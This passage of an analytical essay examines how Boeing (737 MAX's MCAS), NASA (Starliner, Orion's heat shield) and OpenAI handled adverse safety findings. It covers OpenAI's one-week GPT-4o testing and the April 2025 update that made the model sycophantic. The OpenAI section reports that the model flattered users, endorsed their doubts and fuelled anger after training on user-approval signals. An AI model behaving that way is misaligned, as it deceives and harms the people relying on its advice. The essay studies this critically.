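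Boeing chose "hazardous", a rating that did not require it to use the second sensor. The higher rating would have been a strong reason to do so, because under FAA guidance quoted by the committee, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe.

The finding was adverse but very uncertain. One slow pilot out of two is statistically compatible with a true share of slow pilots anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The obvious response was to test more pilots and include the alarms that a broken sensor would set off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the combined effect of those alarms.

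Boeing kept track of the finding, repeating it in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last a year after the MAX entered service. It is hard to show that the training promise led Boeing to discount the finding, because there is no rating from before the promise to compare. The promise much more clearly affected what Boeing told others about MCAS.

### Describing MCAS to outsiders

In June 2013 Boeing employees wrote that there might be a "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. They therefore planned to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the stabiliser.

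Boeing points out that the team decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee also concedes that the description was technically accurate and that some papers Boeing gave the FAA called MCAS new. In July 2014 Boeing showed Southwest two slides about it. But according to the notes, Boeing preferred the older label because of cost and regulatory scrutiny, not because it was clearer for pilots.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the meeting that approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner had heard about it.

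That November, Forkner messaged a colleague that MCAS had activated at low speed in a simulator session and that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The messages became public in 2019. His lawyer later said he was describing a faulty simulator. On the more damaging reading, Forkner now knew that the FAA had approved the manual based on false information, and he had a chance to correct it. In January 2017 the FAA, again at Boeing's request, removed MCAS from its own report on pilot training.

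The removal also weakened the case for the "hazardous" rating. The engineer in 2012 had asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react in time, and most airline pilots now had no way of knowing it existed. Boeing could still reply that pilots knew how to handle a runaway stabiliser, so the rating depended on their recognising an MCAS failure as one.

### Questions that stayed inside Boeing

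In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing kept the single-sensor design. After a test flight on 13 June 2016, in which MCAS countered a pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser, the same engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

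Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. His colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is roughly what later happened on both flights.

Engineers and pilots met on 22 June to settle the matter. They agreed to change slightly when MCAS activated, but saw no need to redesign it to handle a faulty sensor, because other systems would also react and MCAS was "small in comparison". They judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing recorded this reasoning in an email about the meeting but not in its formal certification papers.

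Nobody in these exchanges seems to have proposed stopping anything. Unlike Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, the engineers were asking questions, and colleagues with more flying experience answered them confidently. The discussion went on for days and included test pilots, so it is difficult to call it careless. Its weakness was that the people who had to be convinced of a danger could settle the question by judgement, without another test.

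### Delegated certification

The engineer who asked about the sensor was also an authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allowed to check the company's work on its behalf. The FAA relies heavily on such people because it has too few specialists to examine every part of an airliner. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

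At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to, and they worked for the company that had made the training promise. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

The FAA knew something about the redesign. Boeing says that it repeatedly told regulators that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff saw it operate during test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that Boeing had not updated some of the main certification documents to describe the change, and that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments. Some officials could therefore have seen the new version in flight while the official who approved the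 manual still had the old one in mind.

The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that the course would take about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in obtaining the approval.

### Two warnings after certification

In August 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. An authorised representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to the airlines but never sent it, and it did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, later wrote that safety rules did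 not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory in Renton, near Seattle, raised a different problem. He emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that pressure to keep to the schedule was damaging quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production in such conditions, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

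Pierson warned about assembly, not MCAS. His warning does not explain the first crash, because the sensor that failed on that aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic had installed the day before the crash.

### After Lion Air: a second decision

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. Boeing and the FAA had to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep flying. They had much better evidence than in 2016, but reversing their earlier decisions would have meant grounding aircraft that airlines were already using.

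Boeing and the FAA first chose a safeguard, telling pilots on 6 and 7 November respectively to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a bad sensor reading made the nose drop. Neither notice named MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the name from a draft, and the agency later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, told the committee that the notice gave pilots too little understanding of the fault and should have required training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked about it.

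In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because the fleet would last for decades and the repair was supposed to take months. Suppose the fleet flew for 30 years and the risk was even throughout. Fifteen crashes would mean one every two years, and the chance of at least one in the 132 days between the two accidents would be

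1 − e^(−0.5 × 132/365) ≈ 17 per cent.

Boeing had built only a small part of the eventual fleet. If a tenth of that fleet was flying, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. An official who expected a quick repair could have found that risk tolerable.

The service record suggested a higher risk. One MAX had crashed in the first 17 months of service, and at that rate the chance of another crash within 132 days was above 20 per cent, even before allowing for fleet growth. A rate based on one accident is very rough, but the gap between 2 and 20 per cent was a good reason to do more than send out a notice. The FAA could have required simulator training without grounding any aircraft.

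That month Boeing also told the FAA that it had not used a simulator to test the combined failures that could lead to an unwanted activation, and had not redone its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA found no breach of its rules. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and attributed it to poor piloting. Ten months later he told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the FAA's risk estimate.

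In January 2019 Boeing was still defending its promise about training, and asked the FAA to require only Level A training for the revised MCAS, a lower level than before the first crash. The FAA replied on 1 March that the changes might not qualify for Level A. Nine days later, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

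China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on the 12th and Canada on the 13th. The FAA said on the 11th that it had no plans to ground the plane, but did so later on the 13th after finding similarities between the two crashed flights. Its order lasted 20 months. The other regulators had required evidence that the plane was safe to keep flying, while the FAA waited for evidence that the crashes had a common cause.

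### Boeing's defence, and what investigators made of it

Boeing argued that it had followed the certification rules and used accepted assumptions about pilots. Its experts had considered a faulty sensor and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood procedures. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, said that Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

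This has some support. The FAA's draft review after the first crash identified no breaches of its rules. The day before that crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them what to do.

The NTSB examined that flight and the two that crashed, and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. On these flights, a failed sensor set off several misleading alarms, which do not normally accompany a runaway stabiliser. The international panel found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Boeing's assumption was therefore standard but unproven, and Boeing had a test result that counted against it.

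Indonesia's investigators criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information about the system. In a simulator, they found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. They also faulted the airline's maintenance and the crew. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that the MAX might have complied with the rules, and concluded that the rules were therefore inadequate. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

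### The criminal case

The courts dealt with a narrower question, whether Boeing had deceived the FAA. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out the history. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the deception, and the department agreed to postpone the prosecution and eventually drop it if the company met certain conditions. Prosecutors charged Forkner separately with fraud. He was the only employee to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

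In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. A year later the department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would in return pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that the deal let it choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but warned, according to ArcaMax, that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public.

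Some of the victims' families challenged both agreements. In 2023 a district court found that the department had violated their right to be consulted about the first agreement, but left it in place. The Fifth Circuit ruled that their appeal was premature. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that Boeing's breach had made the challenge to the first agreement moot, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the court had first told them they were too early and then that they were too late. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported that the court refused in May to rehear the case.

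## NASA's Starliner and Orion, 2022 to 2026: adverse findings with crews already assigned

While the 737 MAX case was in the courts, Boeing was trying to certify Starliner, a capsule built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In August 2024 NASA decided that Starliner was too risky to bring its first two astronauts home, and they waited another six months to return in a SpaceX spacecraft. NASA also decided to send four other astronauts around the Moon in Orion, a capsule with a type of heat shield that had shed pieces on an earlier flight. They returned in April 2026. NASA made both decisions under rules it had adopted after losing a second space shuttle.

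### What NASA changed after Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. At launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers cancelled the request.

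The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers who deferred to cumbersome regulations instead of the fundamentals of safety. It had expected a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent" one that the Rogers Commission described in 1986. Its main remedy was an independent technical authority. The shuttle programme had been granting itself exceptions to technical requirements, and Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte's objection: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the board's text, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only the new authority would be able to waive a technical standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and headquarters would fund it directly.

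NASA adopted the principle but not the exact design. Its 2004 plan for returning to flight describes a new NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which tests and reviews problems independently. The agency later gave its engineering, safety and medical officials, known as technical authorities, a chain of command separate from the programme managers'. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which can rise level by level to the head of the agency. Before a programme manager can accept a risk to human life, the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, and the people who will bear it, or their managers, must consent.

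NASA's formal rules allow several people to stop a flight, but the rules depend on how managers treat the people who use them, and there were early doubts about that. A critical review of the return to flight, preserved by SpaceRef, praised NASA's workforce but found that "leadership and managerial shortfalls" had made the effort slower and more expensive than necessary.

### Starliner's earlier faults

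In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion, to carry its astronauts. It wanted two different spacecraft so that one could keep flying if the other could not, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner was still uncertified in 2024, and by 2025 the company had absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs.

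Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, described the capsule's history in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026).

| Date | Event | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | First test flight, no crew | A clock error made the thrusters fire too much; ten failed, and the capsule entered the wrong orbit |
| August 2021 | Countdown to second test flight | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut |
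| May 2022 | Second test flight, no crew | Three thrusters failed |

Isaacman wrote that the investigations after these flights often stopped at the direct cause or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly". Some of the diagnoses were wrong. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, which draws on NASA's 2026 investigation report, tests before the first flight, in 2019, showed that the thrusters might exceed the temperature limits to which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the question, which the investigators called "effectively mischaracterizing the severity" of the problem.

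The decision is easier to understand because Starliner has many small thrusters and can manage without a few of them. It lost three in 2022 and still docked. But spare thrusters protect a crew only if the thrusters fail for separate reasons. Starliner's thrusters sit close together in housings that trap heat, so several can overheat together when used heavily. NASA and Thiokol made a similar mistake when they relied on Challenger's second O-ring.

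### The helium leak and the launch

Starliner uses helium to push propellant into its thrusters. In May 2024, with the capsule already on top of its rocket, engineers found a small helium leak. Replacing the seal would have meant removing the capsule from the rocket. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, told reporters that the capsule could tolerate four more leaks, or this one growing a hundredfold. NASA and Boeing decided to launch without a repair.

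The review of the leak also found a more serious flaw, in which an unlikely combination of failures could leave Starliner without enough thrusters to slow down and leave orbit. SpaceQ (2026) reports that this flaw had existed since early in the design, and that nobody had identified it until the preparations for the crewed flight. Engineers devised a backup way to leave orbit with fewer thrusters, and the flight went ahead.

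Stich's reasoning about the known leak may have been sound, and Starliner never ran short of helium. But seven of the eight helium manifolds leaked in flight, most probably because the oxidiser had degraded a seal material used throughout the system. NASA had treated the known leak as a local fault with a comfortable margin, when it was a symptom of a shared defect.

Pressure to launch had been building for years. NASA had scheduled more than thirty launch attempts for the crewed test, and in one five-year period the programme spent 41 of 60 months within six months of a planned launch date. A year-long test campaign could not fit before a launch that close, although the repeated delays left enough time for several. The investigators wrote that constantly being close to launch had restricted work to reduce risk. Witnesses also told them of a belief that the programme's managers "could only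 succeed if Starliner launched". Unlike the record of missed launch dates, these accounts were given from memory after the flight had gone wrong, and hindsight may have influenced them.

### Five failed thrusters and a summer of tests

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a planned stay of about eight days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward and its steering was impaired, so Wilmore took manual control. Controllers restarted four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. The investigators approved of the decision to continue, because backing away could have made the thrusters worse.

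Engineers at NASA's White Sands site in New Mexico then put a thruster of the same kind through firings like those in the flight, and it lost thrust in a similar way. Heat had deformed the poppet, a small Teflon part inside the oxidiser valve, so that it partly blocked the flow. Some of the oxidiser had probably also vaporised before reaching the thruster.

Boeing and NASA drew different conclusions from these tests. Boeing thought that it now understood the fault, that firings at the station had shown most of the thrusters working well, and that using them more gently would get the two crew members home. NASA's engineers were less confident. Reproducing the fault on the ground had shown them its likely cause, but they could not see inside the valves in orbit. They could not predict how the damaged valves would behave during the long firing needed to leave orbit, or how much longer the thrusters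 would last.

On 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return empty.

### How NASA reached the decision

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, at first praised the agency's handling of the mission (Tribou, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, 2025). By December 2025 the panel was more critical. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former shuttle commander, said that NASA should have started from the position that Starliner was "no-go for return" until engineers could show that the failures would not recur (Ars Technica, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Some of the people involved felt instead that they had to show that the capsule was unsafe. This was the same reversal of the burden of proof that Robert Lund noticed too late at Thiokol.

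The reforms after Columbia should have helped here. NASA had declared the uncrewed 2019 test a "high-visibility close call", a formal label that leads to an independent investigation. It made no such declaration in 2024, when two people had temporarily lost full control of their spacecraft. People with a stake in the outcome had a say in that decision, and Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced it. Without a declaration, the safety office did not take over the inquiry, and the commercial crew programme investigated its own mission. Gizmodo quotes Precourt's finding that for an excessive time "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear".

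NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people about the summer's meetings, and several remembered shouting. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one interviewee: "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Engineers outside the programme complained that it excluded them from important decisions and, like Boeing, shared data selectively. The programme's own staff felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision on how to bring the crew home was made at one of them.

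The panel's early praise and its later criticism are compatible, because NASA made a good decision by a process that could easily have produced a bad one. Crew safety was the main subject throughout, by the investigators' own account, and the doubters won. But if engineers stop speaking up, NASA may lack information it needs for the next decision, even if this one went the right way. The interviews are anonymous recollections, however, and the most quotable ones probably came from the unhappiest people.

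### The empty return and the repairs

Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September, and Wilmore and Williams would have survived in it. The landing is weak support for Boeing's position, though, because a thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, leaving no spare for one direction of control. The investigators concluded that losing the remaining thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew". The leading theory is corrosion, which is a different fault, in a different part of the capsule, from the one engineers had spent the summer studying. A risk estimate for a crewed return based only on the known faults would therefore have been too low.

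In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category covers both shuttle losses, but also any accident costing more than $2 million, and Isaacman put the cost of this one at about a hundred times that. Space.com's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) reported that the helium leaks and thruster failures were still unresolved in March. NASA's inspector general blamed the unresolved faults partly on overconfidence in older designs and an "unachievable schedule", according to Texas Public Radio's *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch* (2026).

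Isaacman has promised not to fly another crew until engineers have corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. He also still wants two providers, a goal that his investigators blamed for the programme's tolerance of risk. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* reports that the current reason for this goal is SpaceX's eventual retirement of Dragon. That is a good reason to keep repairing Starliner, but it will also put pressure on whoever judges the repairs.

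### Orion's heat shield

Artemis is NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In its first mission, in late 2022, an Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew and came home safely. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the capsule's heat shield is 16.5 feet across and covered in blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and slowly erodes to carry heat away. Engineers had expected the Avcoat to erode evenly, but after the flight they found that charred pieces had broken off in more than a hundred places.

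NASA named the four astronauts for the second mission, Artemis II, in April 2023, long before it knew the cause. Their capsule already had a shield of the same design. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, May 2024) reported that engineers were studying two remedies, a modified shield and a different path through the atmosphere. It also reported unexpected melting around the bolts that join the crew capsule to its service module. NASA responded by changing the bolts slightly and adding heat protection.

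The damage to Orion's heat shield showed that NASA's predictions for the shield were wrong. How dangerous the damage was remained debatable, because the cabin had stayed cool and a crew aboard would have been unharmed. NASA had kept flying the shuttle after a similar discovery about its O-rings, but this time it postponed the crewed mission and looked for the cause.

In December 2024, NASA attributed the cracking in Orion's Avcoat heat shield to the way the capsule slows down. Orion dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. During the first dip, heat turns some of the Avcoat's resin into gas, which normally escapes through the porous char on the surface. As Orion rose, the surface cooled and char formed more slowly, but heat already inside the blocks kept producing gas. Where the material was not porous enough, the trapped gas built up pressure and cracked the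 char. Tests before the flight had used stronger, steadier heating, so porous char formed and the gas escaped. When engineers reproduced the weaker heating between the dips, the samples cracked. An independent review team agreed with the explanation.

NASA decided to keep the heat shield and shorten the distance Orion travelled between entering the atmosphere and landing, so that the blocks spent less time in the conditions that had cracked them. For later missions, it changed how it makes Avcoat so that the material would be porous throughout. This was a release with safeguards, and by planning a new shield, NASA admitted that it would not choose the old one again.

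### The objections, and what NASA answered

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, was the best-known critic. He argued that NASA could not predict when a crack would start or how far it would spread, and that tests on small samples could not show how a whole shield would behave. The new path had never been flown. The Artemis II shield was also less porous than the first one, which made trapped gas more likely according to NASA's own theory. Camarda thought NASA was repeating the reasoning that had preceded both shuttle disasters.

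Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with experience of heat shields, had his own doubts but came to think that NASA understood the problem well enough to fly. In case it was wrong, NASA had also heated the structure underneath the Avcoat as if whole blocks had come away, and its engineers concluded that the structure would hold long enough to protect the crew. This test addressed the objection better than any refinement of the cracking model could have, because it did not depend on the model. It still depended on laboratory heating being a fair imitation of a return from the Moon.

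Isaacman reviewed the evidence with engineers and critics in January 2026 and kept to the plan. The case for flying Orion was much stronger than the case for launching Starliner with its thruster risk had been, because engineers had found a cause, reproduced it, changed the conditions that produced it and tested a worse failure than they expected. But, as Camarda objected, nobody had yet tried the new path without a crew.

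### What the landing showed

Artemis II splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April 2026 after nearly ten days in space. Photographs of a white patch on the capsule led to claims online that the heat shield had failed. NASA replied that the patch matched its test results, according to Scripps News' *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* (2026). After a first inspection, the agency found that the shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", as quoted in Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?*. NASA (2026) described the char loss as minimal and planned to use images taken from aircraft to work out when it had happened, then examine the shield in detail in Florida.

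A safe landing alone says little about whether the critics were right. Suppose that before the flight someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Camarda was right and the risk of disaster was 1 in 10, and an 80 per cent chance that NASA was right and it was 1 in 1,000. The crew would probably survive either way. After a safe landing, the probability that Camarda was right becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.999) ≈ 18 per cent,

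which is hardly a change.

The condition of the shield is better evidence, because the two sides disagreed about how it would behave. Suppose minimal char loss had a 90 per cent chance on NASA's theory and a 25 per cent chance on Camarda's. Seeing it would then lower the 18 per cent to about 6. The figures are invented, but they show why the inspection was more informative than the splashdown. NASA did not have this evidence when it chose to fly, so the case for its decision has to rest on the tests and the changed path.

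### Another spacecraft, another path

As with aid to Pakistan, the case for stopping depended on how much risk it would remove and how serious its drawbacks were. With Wilmore and Williams at the station, switching to Dragon would remove most of the risk, since it had already carried many crews. The drawbacks were considerable but bearable. SpaceX's next mission launched without two of its astronauts to free seats for the pair, and a visit of about eight days became one of 286. For a few weeks after Starliner left, they would have had to ride in the cargo space of another Dragon in an emergency. NASA could accept these drawbacks without agreeing with Boeing about how risky Starliner was, because even the lower estimates were hard to defend when a proven spacecraft was available.

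Orion had no such substitute, as no other spacecraft was ready to carry a crew around the Moon. It could, however, return by a different path, which reduced flexibility about where and when to land but did not require a new capsule. Replacing the heat shield would probably have taken a year or more, and whether that delay was worthwhile depended on how much the new path reduced the risk. If the old path carried a 3 per cent risk, the new path 1 per cent, and a new shield 0.5 per cent, the new shield would remove only half a percentage point of risk once NASA had adopted the new path. If Camarda was right and the new path lowered the risk only to, say, 2.5 per cent, a new shield would remove two points.

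NASA had an alternative to Starliner before the launch but did not use it. Dragon had been taking crews to the station for four years, so Wilmore and Williams could have stayed on the ground while Boeing repaired the thrusters and seals, without leaving the station short of astronauts. That would have been safer than a rescue and probably cheaper. But another long delay threatened the goal of having two providers, however well Dragon performed. Once the crew was in orbit, NASA could use Dragon to protect them and still keep Starliner in the programme. Starliner's next flight, carrying only cargo, is due in January 2027, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026).

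## OpenAI in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o's short testing period, a flattering update and a delayed open model

NASA could not bring Starliner back to the factory once it was in orbit. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it within a day, so a mistaken release is much easier to correct. But if the company lets people download the model, it can never recall the copies. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, made both kinds of release in 2024 and 2025. Its practice has changed since then, and in August 2026 it delayed a model called Astra for fear of what hackers could do with it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

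### One week to test GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the testing procedure it had written for this. Three unnamed people told The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

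A representative of the team that ran the tests, who was also unnamed but defended the company, confirmed the critics' claim that testing took a single week. Unlike the critics, he thought this was long enough to complete the tests, but he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

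Jan Leike, who had helped lead another safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders complained of rushed safety work, but he had left OpenAI in February, so his remark is evidence about the company's habits rather than these tests.

The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2024) reports in its GPT-4o system card that more than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, tried various versions of the model. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features at launch to continue its safety work.

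Nobody has reported an adverse finding that OpenAI ignored, and even the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The launch date affected how hard the company looked. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that full testing would find it nine times in ten but a rushed week only six times in ten. If full testing finds nothing, the chance that the ability is there anyway is

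(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

After a rushed week of testing that finds nothing, the risk is about 2 per cent. On these made-up numbers, the short test leaves four times as much risk as the longer one, although readers would see the same clean result from both.

The team did prepare for bad results. In April, according to the representative, it agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was close to what Shevlane and colleagues recommend, and it made holding back the newer version much easier. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. But it had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little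 time to analyse them. This increased the risk that OpenAI would realise too late that it needed the earlier version.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4o after the launch. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how this happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

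In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

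Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. But some of the experts who talked to the model before each launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the experts' impressions alone, but decided to launch it.

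By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This finding concerned the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, but here the people at risk were ordinary users asking for advice. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

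### Why the numbers won

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees later spoke to The New York Times, whose article the Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The republished version reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update, known internally as HH, felt off. The Decoder, summarising the same article, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The strength of the original objection remains uncertain, because OpenAI had a reason to play it down and employees looking back had a reason to emphasise it.

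The burden of proof explains the decision to release the update better than a deadline does. OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce, so no customer was waiting for it. OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update "despite positive evaluations", which left the testers to justify a delay. They could not quantify their unease, just as Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger's O-rings. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

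The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it by measuring users' approval. A flattering model would be expected to do well. Suppose OpenAI had begun with a 20 per cent suspicion that the update was sycophantic, and that a good A/B result was 90 per cent likely if it was and 60 per cent likely if it was not. The good result should then have raised the suspicion to

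(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27 per cent.

If testers would complain about half of all sycophantic updates but only 15 per cent of the others, their complaint would again raise the probability that the update was sycophantic, to about 56 per cent.

The best defence of the launch is that the last of those figures might be wrong. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, whether good or bad, their unease doesn't help tell the two apart, and OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. Four employees said users given HH were more likely to come back daily, and The Decoder reports that return rates had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success.

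Quantitative findings did not always lead OpenAI to act quickly, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that a study by OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people in marathon sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the suggestion lapsed for months. Their objection had some merit, since unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. Still, OpenAI had discounted another warning because it lacked numbers, so its response probably depended on how welcome the evidence was as well as on its form.

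After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good, added tests for sycophancy, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These rules make qualitative impressions valid grounds for stopping a release. However, OpenAI did not specify how strong an impression must be or who would decide, so a manager with good A/B results could still judge it too weak.

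### The open model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight model since GPT-2, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

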